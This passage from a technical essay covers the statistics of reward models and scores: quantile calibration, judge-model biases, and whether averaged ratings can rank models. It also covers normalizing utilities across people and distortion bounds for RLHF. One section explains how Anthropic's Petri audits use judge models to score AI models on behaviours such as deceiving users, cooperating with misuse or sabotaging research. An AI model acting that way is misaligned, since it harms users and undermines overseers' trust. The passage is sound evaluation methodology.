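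If ties are negligible, the calibrated rewards of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their variance is then 1/12 on every prompt, so no reward model can start with the bunched scores that slowed training in the experiments above.

Calibration discards information about how much better one answer is than another. A model's average calibrated reward is its win rate against the reference model, so it also ignores severity. Suppose the reference model recommends a lethal dose 10% of the time, gives a clumsy but safe answer 45% of the time and gives a polished one 45% of the time. The calibrated rewards are 0.05, 0.325 and 0.775, so moving from lethal to clumsy gains 0.275, while moving from clumsy to polished gains 0.45. These gaps reflect how often the reference model gives each answer and would change with a different reference model.

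Balashankar and colleagues then apply a further transformation, chosen to suit the way people will use the model. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by n × u^(n−1). With n = 4, an answer near the top becomes four times as likely and a median one half as likely. Training should therefore concentrate on the top quantiles, and the reward e^(10u), where u is the calibrated reward, does this. For safety, they consider an attacker who draws n answers and keeps the worst, and they use −e^(−10u) to put the weight on the bottom quantiles. Both functions are strictly increasing, so they change training without changing any ranking. (Developers who add several rewards together sometimes use another increasing transformation, the log-sigmoid, for a different purpose.)

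They tested the method on PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, estimating each quantile from 100 reference answers per prompt. With 95% probability, all the estimates for a prompt are within 0.14 of the true quantiles. Compared with the best existing method, it improved best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries, and worst-of-4 win rates by up to 5% for harmlessness. With ordinary sampling and no further transformation, it did better on helpfulness and harmlessness and about equally well on summaries.

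A larger reward model judged these comparisons, and it matched human preferences only 76–78% of the time. Because the main measure was win rate, the results also can't show whether ignoring gaps made severe failures more common.

### Scores as probabilities

"Calibration" has a second meaning. A reward model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, outcomes it gives a 70% probability occur 70% of the time. This property does depend on the unit. If a model correctly predicts 73% for some pairs, doubling its scores raises the prediction to 88%, which is 15 percentage points too high, but leaves its ranking accuracy unchanged.

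The two kinds of calibration can conflict. InfAlign's calibrated rewards never differ by more than 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula can't convert them into a probability above about 73%, even for pairs on which almost everyone agrees. InfAlign calls reward models "miscalibrated" when their scores don't match their quantiles. This describes the scale of the scores, and the models' probabilities may still be accurate.

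Thies, Bengs and colleagues measured the second kind on RewardBench 2 in *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026). They left out a category that allows several correct answers, so each test item had one correct answer and three incorrect ones. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, to turn the four answers' scores into probabilities of being best. Then they sorted the predictions into ten bins and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of answers there that were correct.

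Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence matches correctness less closely in mathematics and precise instructions because a small mistake there can make an answer completely wrong. They leave open whether training with better-calibrated reward models produces better language models.

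Good calibration isn't enough either. A reward model that gave all four answers a probability of 25% would have no calibration error on this test, because a quarter of the answers are correct, but it would be useless for choosing between them. The test also measures how often an answer is correct, which can differ from how often people prefer it. If 30% of annotators reasonably prefer the other answer, a model that predicts 70% describes their preferences accurately, but it would score as underconfident on a benchmark with a single correct answer.

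### What each use requires

| Use of the reward model | What it has to get right | Harmless changes to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | Order of the answers to each prompt | Any increasing transformation, separately for each prompt |
| RLHF on raw scores | Gaps in a unit shared by all prompts, with enough spread among likely answers | A constant for each prompt; a common multiplier, if β changes with it |
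| RLHF on quantiles | Order relative to the reference model's answers | Any increasing transformation, separately for each prompt |
| Predicting people's choices | Gaps in the unit that the choice formula fixes | A constant for each prompt |
| Accepting or rejecting a single answer | Which side of a meaningful threshold the answer falls on | Any increasing transformation, if the threshold changes with the scores |

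High accuracy supports the first use most directly, provided the benchmark's answers resemble the ones the language model will produce. None of these properties ensures that the score stays the same when an answer is reworded.

The last use requires tying reward scores to levels of quality, which comparisons alone can't do. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a reward model that predicts a probability for each of several ordered ratings. Training on comparisons uses only the order of these ratings, so the researchers add labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" that tie parts of the rating scale to levels of quality. The method improved accuracy on reward model benchmarks by 2.9–7.4%. But a model can order pairs correctly and still set the threshold for acceptable answers in the wrong place, so a developer using the threshold should measure how often it accepts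 bad answers and rejects good ones.

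## Can averaged ratings and judge scores be trusted to rank models?

Many alignment scores are averages of ratings that people or language models give to individual answers or conversations. On a typical misalignment scale, 1 means nothing went wrong and 10 means something went badly wrong. The average depends on how much worse each rating is assumed to be than the one below it, and evaluators rarely measure those differences.

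### How an automated audit produces a score

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits, in October 2025. The company has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

An audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario to test. An auditor model follows it, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools that the target model calls. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then reads the whole record, including the abandoned branches, and scores it on dimensions such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 such dimensions.

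Each dimension is scored from 1 to 10, and on most dimensions a higher score is worse. Safety Research's *Scorer*, the manual for the original judge, and Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, which covers the current version, both give this range. If researchers run a scenario several times, the software averages the scores by default. It can also take the median, the most common score or the maximum, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*.

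Published comparisons use a scale from 0 to 1. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each tested every target in 181 scenarios, and three judge models scored each target's 362 transcripts. Each point in the charts is therefore an average of 1,086 scores.

Anthropic warns that these averages are mainly meaningful relative to each other, because they depend on the largely arbitrary number of scenarios that could bring out the behaviour. If researchers add scenarios on which every model gets the lowest score, all the gaps between models shrink by the same factor and the order stays the same. Meridian Labs similarly advises users to compare differences between runs and to keep the scoring instructions fixed. This advice deals with an arbitrary zero and unit, but it doesn't help if the step from 9 to 10 represents a much larger change in behaviour than the step from 1 to 2.

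### A recoding that reverses the verdict

Suppose model A scores 5 in 10% of runs and 1 in the rest, while model B scores 10 in 3% of runs and 1 in the rest. Someone who thinks 10 is far too low a score for such bad behaviour might count it as 30.

| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, original scores | 1.40 | 1.27 | B |
| Mean, with 10 counted as 30 | 1.40 | 1.87 | A |
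| Median, either way | 1 | 1 | Tie |

The recoding reverses the ranking of the models without changing the order of the scores. If 1 and 5 keep their values, the ranking reverses once a 10 counts as more than 14.3. The median doesn't reflect either kind of misbehaviour, because each model behaves well in most runs.

If researchers keep only the maximum (worst) score from repeated runs, the ranking can also depend on the number of runs, even when the scale stays the same. Suppose the percentages above are the chances of each score on every run of every scenario. With 13 runs per scenario, the worst scores average 3.98 for A and 3.94 for B, so B still looks slightly better. With 14 runs, the averages are 4.08 for A and 4.12 for B, so A looks better.

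### When no recoding can reverse it

We can tell from the scores themselves whether a reversal is possible. Let u(k) be the value assigned to score k, and think of a run that scores 5 as having climbed four steps from 1. The mean is then

mean = u(1) + the sum, for k from 2 to 10, of [u(k) − u(k − 1)] × P(score ≥ k)

In a model's mean score, each step's size is multiplied by the share of runs that get at least that far. The difference between two models' means is therefore a weighted sum of the differences between their shares, with the step sizes as weights.

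| Share of runs scoring at least | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 10% | 3% | +7 points |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 | 0% | 3% | −3 points |

With equal steps, the difference is 4 × 0.07 − 5 × 0.03 = 0.13, which matches the means of 1.40 and 1.27. A monotone transformation can give the steps any positive sizes. If every entry in the last column had the same sign, no choice of sizes could change the sign of the sum. Here the signs differ, so A has the higher mean if the upper steps are large enough, and B does if the lower ones are.

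This is the first-order stochastic dominance condition introduced earlier. It means that the two cumulative distribution curves, which give the share of runs at or below each score, don't cross.

### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have debated the same problem in happiness surveys. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argued that the conditions for ranking two groups by average happiness are unlikely ever to hold. They re-examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in all of them, using transformations they considered plausible. These areas, which they had also covered in a 2018 companion paper, include the link between happiness and age and the effect of marriage.

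Their argument also applies to the ordered probit, a common statistical model which assumes that a continuous, normally distributed (bell-shaped) level of happiness lies behind the answers. If happiness varies more in one group than in the other, a larger share of that group is at each extreme, so the cumulative distributions must cross. Suppose one group has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.5. The first group is happier on average. But if true happiness is the exponential of these numbers, each group's average is e^(mean + variance/2), which is 1.82 for the first group and 2.12 for the second. Bond and Lang report that whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether the model uses a normal or a log-normal distribution.

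Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) replied in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that a reversal may be possible but still implausible. They traced reversals to effects that differ in direction across the scale. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, for example, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell as national income per person grew. Coding the three answers as 1, 2 and 3 makes average happiness fall slightly with income. Average happiness instead rises with income if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy".

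Kaiser and Vendrik admit that a ratio of 2.11 isn't absurd. However, no coding of the three answers makes the rise in happiness statistically significant. Even if the upper step shrinks to zero, the p-value is 0.13. In German data, reversals by relabelling were impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined. They regard Bond and Lang's other reversals as speculative because those depend on how happiness varies among people who gave the same answer, which the survey doesn't measure.

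### How uneven are real scales?

Both sides relied partly on intuition about which transformations are plausible. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, replaced some of this intuition with a measurement. They calculate the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring points on a scale and divide it by its largest possible value. The result, C, is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole range.

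They then asked about 1,100 people in the US and UK to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and to space the eleven points along a line as they had understood them. The points started in random positions, for which C averages about 0.3. The average C was 0.17 after excluding people who failed checks and correcting for those who hadn't moved the points far enough. Other methods, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, gave similar figures, so people's scales are uneven but not extremely so.

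Kaiser and Lepinteur also reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimated effects. About 60% of the results change sign under at least one monotone transformation, but only about 25% do so with a plausible amount of unevenness. Sixteen papers on subjects such as trust and attitudes to risk gave similar results. About 95% of the effects significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level under every monotone transformation, while those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 were fragile. Ratios of effects, such as how much income would offset unemployment, were much less stable than signs.

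The 25% is an upper estimate of how many signs are wrong for this reason, because it includes every result that any transformation up to the plausible level would reverse, even one with a shape that nobody's scale has. It is still high enough to make a routine check worthwhile.

Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula gives the smallest unevenness that would reverse the ranking of models A and B. Counting a 10 as 30 is drastic, with a C of 0.69, but a C of 0.10 is enough to reverse the ranking. At that value, each step above 5 is about 1.9 times as large as each step below it. This is less uneven than the average person's life satisfaction scale, so the ranking is fragile even by their standard.

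More data wouldn't fix this. With 362 independent transcripts per model, the difference of 0.13 between A and B is only about 1.3 times its standard error. With about 900 per model, the same difference would be statistically significant, but the same mild recoding would still reverse it, so significance and dominance have to be checked separately.

Evidence that raters use a misalignment scale evenly doesn't show that harm rises evenly along it. A judge might space its scores evenly by how seriously a model misbehaved, while the evaluator regards the most serious misbehaviour as disproportionately harmful. This problem mostly doesn't arise with happiness scales.

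### Averaged ratings of generated text

Researchers in text generation faced this problem before judge models were common. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers using Likert scales, such as ratings from 1 to 5, treated the points as equally spaced. Only one of them justified doing so.

They also show that equal spacing isn't enough. Suppose an annotator's true opinion of a text is a number between 0 and 5, rounded up to give a whole rating. System X always produces texts worth 2.9, and system Y produces texts worth 2.1 half the time and 3.1 half the time. X always gets a 3, while Y gets a 3 half the time and a 4 half the time. Y's average rating is therefore higher, at 3.5, even though its true average is only 2.6. Rounding can reverse a comparison like this only when the true averages are less than one point apart, which is common when a new system slightly improves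 on an old one.

In a 2022 experiment, annotators judged stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers expected five results, such as a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one. Averaged five-point ratings recovered two of the five. An alternative method recovered all five. In that method, annotators read a fixed sample from two systems and then estimated the probability that they would prefer one system to the other.

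The experiment shows that the standard method can perform badly, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The two methods use different questions as well as different scales, and the five expected results were assumptions about what readers would prefer. The models are also long out of date. The rounding argument still applies to any judge, human or machine, that gives whole numbers.

### How judge models use a scale

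Converting a judge's scores to another scale is different from asking the judge to use that scale. Scales from 1 to 7 and from −3 to 3 differ only by a constant of 4, so converting recorded scores from one to the other is harmless. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that judges don't always treat the two scales as equivalent. They asked ten models to rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each, on four scales and with three levels of detail in the instructions, then converted every rating to the 1-to-7 range and compared it with human ratings.

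Most of the effects were small. The average judge's overall bias was 0.11 points. Changing the scale alone moved the measured bias by an average of 0.06 points for sentiment and 0.19 for toxicity, but the largest shift was 0.93. The −3 to 3 scale caused most of the problems, with judges overrating toxicity on it by 0.31 points on average. Without that scale, the average difference between toxicity judges fell to 0.07.

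Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that judges read the 0 as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the range. If so, a harmless sentence that should get a −3 may get a 0, which converts to a 4, while a very toxic sentence keeps its score. This changes the gaps between the sentences' scores and could change their order, so subtracting an average bias wouldn't correct it. More detailed instructions reduced the problem.

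Judges also bunch their scores together. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 open models rate answers to 5,000 prompts one at a time. Some judges' scores averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10 even for answers that GPT-4 had rejected in favour of another. The table shows how three judges scored the pairs.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer scored higher | Tied | Rejected answer scored higher |
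|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A finer scale breaks many ties but puts some of the tied pairs in the wrong order. For InternLM2.5, switching to a ten-point scale added slightly more wrong orderings than right ones. These judges are older and weaker than the ones in current audits, so the exact rates may not apply to newer judges.

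Girrbach and colleagues propose averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives 60% to an 8 and 40% to a 9, the score is 8.4. This removes the randomness of sampling one rating and nearly all the ties, and it raised average accuracy on pairs of answers by up to 5 percentage points. But the weighted average also assumes that ratings are equally spaced. Asking a yes-or-no question and using the probability of "yes" as the score avoids this assumption, but in their tests such scores mostly fell near 0 or 1 and correlated less well with human ratings.

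### What ordinal and Rasch models can repair

Statisticians have models for ordered ratings that don't treat the labels as quantities. One family, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, separates the thing being rated from the difficulty of the question and the severity of the rater. For a misalignment audit, the many-facet Rasch model would be

log[P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ_k

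Here θ is the target model's tendency to misbehave, δ is how hard it is to misbehave in the scenario, and α is how reluctant the judge is to give high scores. The threshold τ_k is how hard it is to move from score k − 1 to score k, and the data determine its value. Counting a 10 as 30 has no effect, because the statistical model uses only the order of the scores.

The Rasch model may leave the ranking unchanged. Adding up the log-odds shows that θ affects the probability of score k only through the term k × θ. If all the target models face the same scenarios and judges, a target with a higher total score therefore always gets a higher θ. The Rasch model ranks A as worse than B, just as the original average does, even though its thresholds can be unevenly spaced. It also assumes that a single number θ describes each target, which rules out distributions that cross. It doesn't help an evaluator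 who believes that B's rare 10s matter more.

Rasch models are more useful when different targets get different judges or scenarios, because a lenient judge would otherwise raise the average of whatever it scored. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, combined a model of this kind with a Bradley-Terry model and applied it to MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge. They corrected for the position and length of answers and for the judge's preference for models from its own developer. The corrected ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with the uncorrected one, so about one in ten pairs of models changed order. Because they corrected several biases at once, these changes don't show how much unequal spacing matters.

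Rasch models can also reveal scale points that don't work as intended. *Rating the Raters* fitted one to nine language models' ratings of hateful comments. On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order, so some intermediate answers were never the most likely ones, however hateful the comment. The language models still agreed well with each other on the violence question, so checking agreement alone would have missed the fault. The language models also spaced the most severe questions further apart than people did, and a misalignment average is most sensitive to that end of the scale.

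### When a severe judge changes the ranking

A judge that subtracts one point from every score doesn't change the order of the models' averages, provided it scores every model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much judges differ in severity. Twelve language models graded 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000, and the most lenient judge's average was 219 points above the most severe judge's. All twelve judges had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so a judge's correlation with human scores is almost no guide to its severity.

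Sunkavalli preregistered a test of whether these differences affect leaderboards, using one that ranked the judges by their agreement with human graders. Correcting for severity swapped 16 pairs of judges, but the largest swap was 0.029 on the agreement scale, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test could detect only reversals above about 0.11, so smaller ones remain possible. It also did not directly examine the ranking of the essays, which correspond to the models in an audit.

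The same study found that judges' severity wasn't always constant across essay quality. In a separate check on four sets of English essays, judges compressed the scale on two sets by scoring good essays more harshly than weak ones. They did the opposite on one set and showed no such pattern on the other. This matters for audits because stretching or compressing part of a scale changes the gaps between scores, which can reverse the order of two models' averages when their score distributions cross.

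Severity also changed between versions of the same judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. An evaluator who scored last year's model with an old judge and this year's with a new one could mistake such a shift for a change in behaviour. Petri can rescore saved transcripts with another judge without repeating the conversations. Rescoring both models' transcripts with the same judge removes a constant shift, and trying several judges shows whether the ranking depends on the judge.

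### How often is the danger real?

The best available estimate of how often recoding matters comes from happiness research, which suggests that large, precisely measured differences usually survive it. In Anthropic's first Petri results, average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44. A plausible recoding would reverse the order of the models at the two ends only if the score distributions were unusual. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were both near 0.15, and Anthropic described Sonnet's lead as slight. Their order could easily depend on the spacing of the scale, sampling error and the choice of judge.

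The problem is more serious for rare, severe behaviour. In the same results, every model's average for deceiving users was below about 0.08. An average of 0.08 could mean that 8% of transcripts got the maximum score and the rest got 0, or that 40% got 0.2 and the rest got 0. A mild recoding of the scores could reverse the ranking of two models with these distributions. A chart of averages doesn't show which distribution a model has, but anyone who runs an audit already has the individual transcript scores that do.

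An evaluator can therefore check how much a ranking depends on the spacing of the scale by comparing the two models' shares of transcripts at or above each score. If one model's share is never lower than the other's, the spacing doesn't matter, although the judge may still be wrong about which transcripts are worse. If the shares cross but only a very uneven scale would reverse the averages, the ranking is reasonably safe. But for two models like A and B, where a mild recoding reverses the averages, the ranking depends on how much worse a 10 is than a 5, and running more transcripts won't settle that.

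## Can scores from different people or objectives be added together?

An evaluator who knows how one person spaces a rating scale still can't simply add that person's scores to someone else's. Each person's choices among gambles determine their utilities only up to an arbitrary zero and unit, and those choices don't show how one person's unit compares with another's. A developer who adds a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score has the same problem, because the two reward models may use different units.

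Suppose two users have preferences about two chatbot behaviors, X and Y. The table shows three sets of numbers that represent the same preferences.

| Numbers | Option | User 1 | User 2 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | X | 0.9 | 0.4 | **1.3** | **0.36** |
| | Y | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| User 2 multiplied by 10 | X | 0.9 | 4 | 4.9 | **3.6** |
| | Y | 0.5 | 6 | **6.5** | 3.0 |
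| User 2 minus 0.3 | X | 0.9 | 0.1 | **1.0** | 0.09 |
| | Y | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | **0.15** |

With the original numbers, user 1 gains 0.4 from X and user 2 loses 0.2, so X has the higher total. Multiplying user 2's numbers by anything above 2 gives X the lower total. Asking either user more questions about their own preferences can't settle which multiplier is right.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports adding utilities. If each person's preferences and society's preferences all satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and society follows any unanimous preference, then a sum of individual utilities represents society's preferences. But the theorem doesn't determine which units to use in the sum.

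An evaluator may not need an exact exchange rate between the users' units. If user 2's unit is worth less than twice user 1's, then X is better. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) develops this kind of approximate comparison and finds that even very weak assumptions can rule out many options.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Economists call the product of people's utilities Nash welfare. Multiplying user 2's numbers by 10 multiplies both products by 10, so their order stays the same. Adding the logarithms of the utilities gives the same order, and a change of unit adds the same constant to each sum.

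Nash welfare depends instead on where each person's zero is set. Subtracting more than 0.15 from user 2's numbers makes Y's product the larger one, because the gap between 0.4 and 0.6 grows in proportion to the values. The zero therefore has to represent a meaningful outcome. In bargaining theory, where the rule originated, it is what each party gets if they fail to agree. A chatbot developer could set the zero at the value of a refusal or of the current model's answer. Even then, the rule only works for options that everyone prefers to the zero, since the product of two negative utilities is positive.

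A rule can also survive one kind of shift but not another. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, choose answers by an average that gives extra weight to dissatisfied raters:

V = −(1/t) × ln(average of e^(−t × rating))

Here t sets how strongly dissatisfaction counts. They point out that adding a constant to every rating adds the same constant to V, which is useful because a reward model's zero is arbitrary. But adding a constant to only one person's ratings can change the choice. With t = 1, the two-user example gives 0.62 for X and 0.55 for Y. Subtracting 1 from user 2's ratings gives −0.11 for X and −0.05 for Y, so the choice switches from X to Y. Doubling everyone's ratings can also change the choice, unless the developer halves t.

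### Putting people on a common scale

Boutilier (2003) studied software that acts for a user without knowing the user's exact utility function. The software can average over the possible functions, but its decisions then depend on which numbers represent each one. As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky explain, Boutilier proved that averaging works if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and gives them the same two values. Fixing these values completely determines each person's scale, but it also assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone.

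In machine translation, evaluators can come close to a shared scale by showing annotators a correct and an incorrect translation as anchors, but open-ended conversation has no single best answer to use this way. Giving everyone the same 0–100 form isn't enough either, because some people may only use scores from 40 to 60. Someone who uses the whole range then has about five times as much influence.

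When people disagree about the best and worst outcomes, an evaluator can still divide each person's scores by some measure of their spread. Three such methods are:

- **Max-min:** divide by the gap between the person's best and worst options.
- **Max-mean:** divide by the gap between the best option and the average option.
- **Variance:** divide by the standard deviation, so that everyone's scores have the same variance.

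Adding two options, Z and W, to the example shows how they differ. User 1 values Z at 0 and user 2 values it at 0.5. Both value W at 0.

| Method | X | Y | Z | W | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sum | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0 | X |
| Max-min | 1.67 | 1.56 | 0.83 | 0 | X |
| Max-mean | 3.41 | 3.58 | 2.22 | 0 | Y |
| Variance | 4.14 | 3.96 | 2.20 | 0 | X |

Multiplying user 2's numbers by 10 puts Y ahead in the original sum but leaves the max-min, max-mean and variance rankings unchanged. Those three rankings still depend on which options are listed. Removing W, which neither user prefers to any other option, shrinks the range of user 2's scores from 0.6 to 0.2. User 2's preference for Y then counts for more, and Y wins under all three methods.

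Stuart Armstrong's essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* deals with the same problem for a person unsure which moral theory is right. It notes that no normalization is independent of irrelevant options or immune to people lying about their preferences, unless it lets one person decide everything or sometimes rejects an option everyone prefers. A commenter on Armstrong's *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* pointed out that someone could rig the result by listing impossible outcomes that are extremely good or bad under one theory.

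The methods differ in other properties.

| Property | Max-min | Max-mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a person's preferences leaves their unit the same | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duplicating an option has no effect | Yes | No | No |
| Splitting a situation by a detail nobody cares about has no effect | Yes | Yes | No |

Max-min has the best record, though Armstrong finds it odd that a disaster nobody would choose can set its scale. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer variance, which they derive from two formal versions of the idea that everyone should have an equal say. Variance is also easier to estimate from a sample of answers, because max-min requires finding the best and worst ones.

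Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that all these methods can produce cyclic choices when applied separately to each decision. In a choice between two options, every method gives each person the same gap between the options' scores, so the decision becomes a majority vote. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the choices form a cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend fixing each person's scale once, across all the decisions that person might face.

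### How much average utility can training lose?

RLHF fits one reward model to choices by many people, so it combines their preferences without anyone choosing a normalization. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how far the result can fall short of the best average utility. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model:

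P(user prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(u(x) − u(y))))

The number s, which is the same for everyone, sets how consistently people choose the answer they value more. (The paper writes β for it.) The distortion of a training method is

best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

in the worst case over all populations of users, with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means that the trained model may provide only a fifth of the achievable average.

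These assumptions determine in advance how different people's utilities compare. Because everyone has the same s, someone who chooses more consistently must have larger utility gaps and so counts for more in the average. The ratio of the best average utility to the model's also requires a meaningful zero. If the best average is 0.5 and the model achieves 0.1, the ratio is 5. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities reduces it to 1.5/1.1, or about 1.4, although nobody's preferences have changed.

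The table gives the worst-case distortion for large s. Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF) trains a model to win at least half its comparisons against any other model that is no further from the reference model.

| Method | No limit on drift | Limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |
| NLHF | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| RLHF or DPO | Between about s and a multiple of s² | Can grow exponentially with s |

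A loss by a factor of about s/2 is unavoidable because the logistic curve flattens. Suppose s is 10 and 31.6% of users value answer a at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining 68.4% value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses a, and the majority chooses it 27% of the time, so a wins half its comparisons. All other pairs also split evenly. When each user makes only one comparison, no method can tell from the data which answer is a, even though the average utility of a is 0.316, against 0.068 for each other answer.

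A gap of 1 is ten times as large as a gap of 0.1, but here it moves the choice probability only about twice as far from one half. If choice probabilities rose linearly with utility gaps, vote shares would give the average gaps exactly, and this loss would disappear. Collecting several comparisons from each user could also help, but Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to methods, including RLHF and NLHF, that avoid favouring an answer that loses to every other answer.

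NLHF reaches the bound because it wins at least half its comparisons against the model with the highest average utility. Bounding the logistic curve above and below with straight lines turns that win rate into a limit on the ratio of average utilities. The limit is the curve's steepest slope divided by its average slope between utility gaps of 0 and 1. For s = 10, it is 2.5/0.5, or 5.

RLHF can do much worse when the comparison data differ from what the model can produce. The next example again uses s = 10 and follows the pattern of the proof.

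| Answer | Utility for 999 users in 1,000 | Utility for the other user | Average utility | Share of wins against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.06% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.10% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | – |

Suppose c appears 2,000 times as often in the comparisons as a or b. Nearly all the evidence about a and b then comes from comparisons with c, so b gets a higher reward than a. This ranking would be harmless if training could make the model give c, which has the highest reward. But if the reference model almost never gives c, the limit on drift keeps c rare. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to b, although a is 100 times better on average. If the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed s.

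The same concern applies to public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena fits a single Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with different tasks, so another model on the list could be about s times as useful on average as the top one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which worries Gölz and colleagues because the ranking depends on which pairs people see.

### Why the 2026 reply is more optimistic

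*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". It replies to an earlier paper that Nika Haghtalab also co-wrote, and the two papers' theorems don't contradict each other. The reply attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model's answers. The earlier paper had said that its example relied on this mismatch and left open what happens without one.

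Oko and colleagues measure the mismatch by B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequencies in the data and in the reference model. They also clip the rewards to a limited range, which the original analysis of RLHF did not do. In a representative setting, the distortion is then roughly proportional to s × B. Because B is a logarithm, a thousandfold mismatch gives a B of only about 7. When the data match the reference model, the distortion is at most a constant times s, and no method can improve on this guarantee except by reducing the constant.

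This weakens the case for replacing RLHF when developers collect comparisons on their own model's answers, but the warning still applies when they reuse comparisons of very different answers. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* claims more than the theorem proves when it states that, with matching data, RLHF can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. For s = 10, the unavoidable loss alone can leave a model with a fifth of the best average utility.

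*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a reason why RLHF may not maximize average welfare. It considers how average welfare would change if a developer gave slightly more weight to one source of training data. Where RLHF settles, these effects average to zero across the sources. Average welfare is highest only when each effect is zero, so giving some sources more weight may still raise it.

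### Requiring every property at once

Developers who want an answer to be both helpful and harmless often train a reward model for each property and add the two scores, perhaps with weights. A very high score for helpfulness can then make up for a low one for harmlessness. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) asked what developers should add instead.

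They start from a goal: the trained model should produce the answers the reference model would give if it gave only good ones. With a parameter β to control the strength of this selection, the target is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

RLHF with utility u leads to a model proportional to π_ref × e^(u/β), as shown earlier. The two agree if u is the logarithm of P(good). To get this probability from comparisons, Wang and colleagues call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under Bradley-Terry, the utility is then

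u = ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))))

where r_ref is the reward of the reference answer. This is the log-sigmoid transformation of the centred reward. An arbitrary constant added to all rewards on a prompt cancels in r − r_ref.

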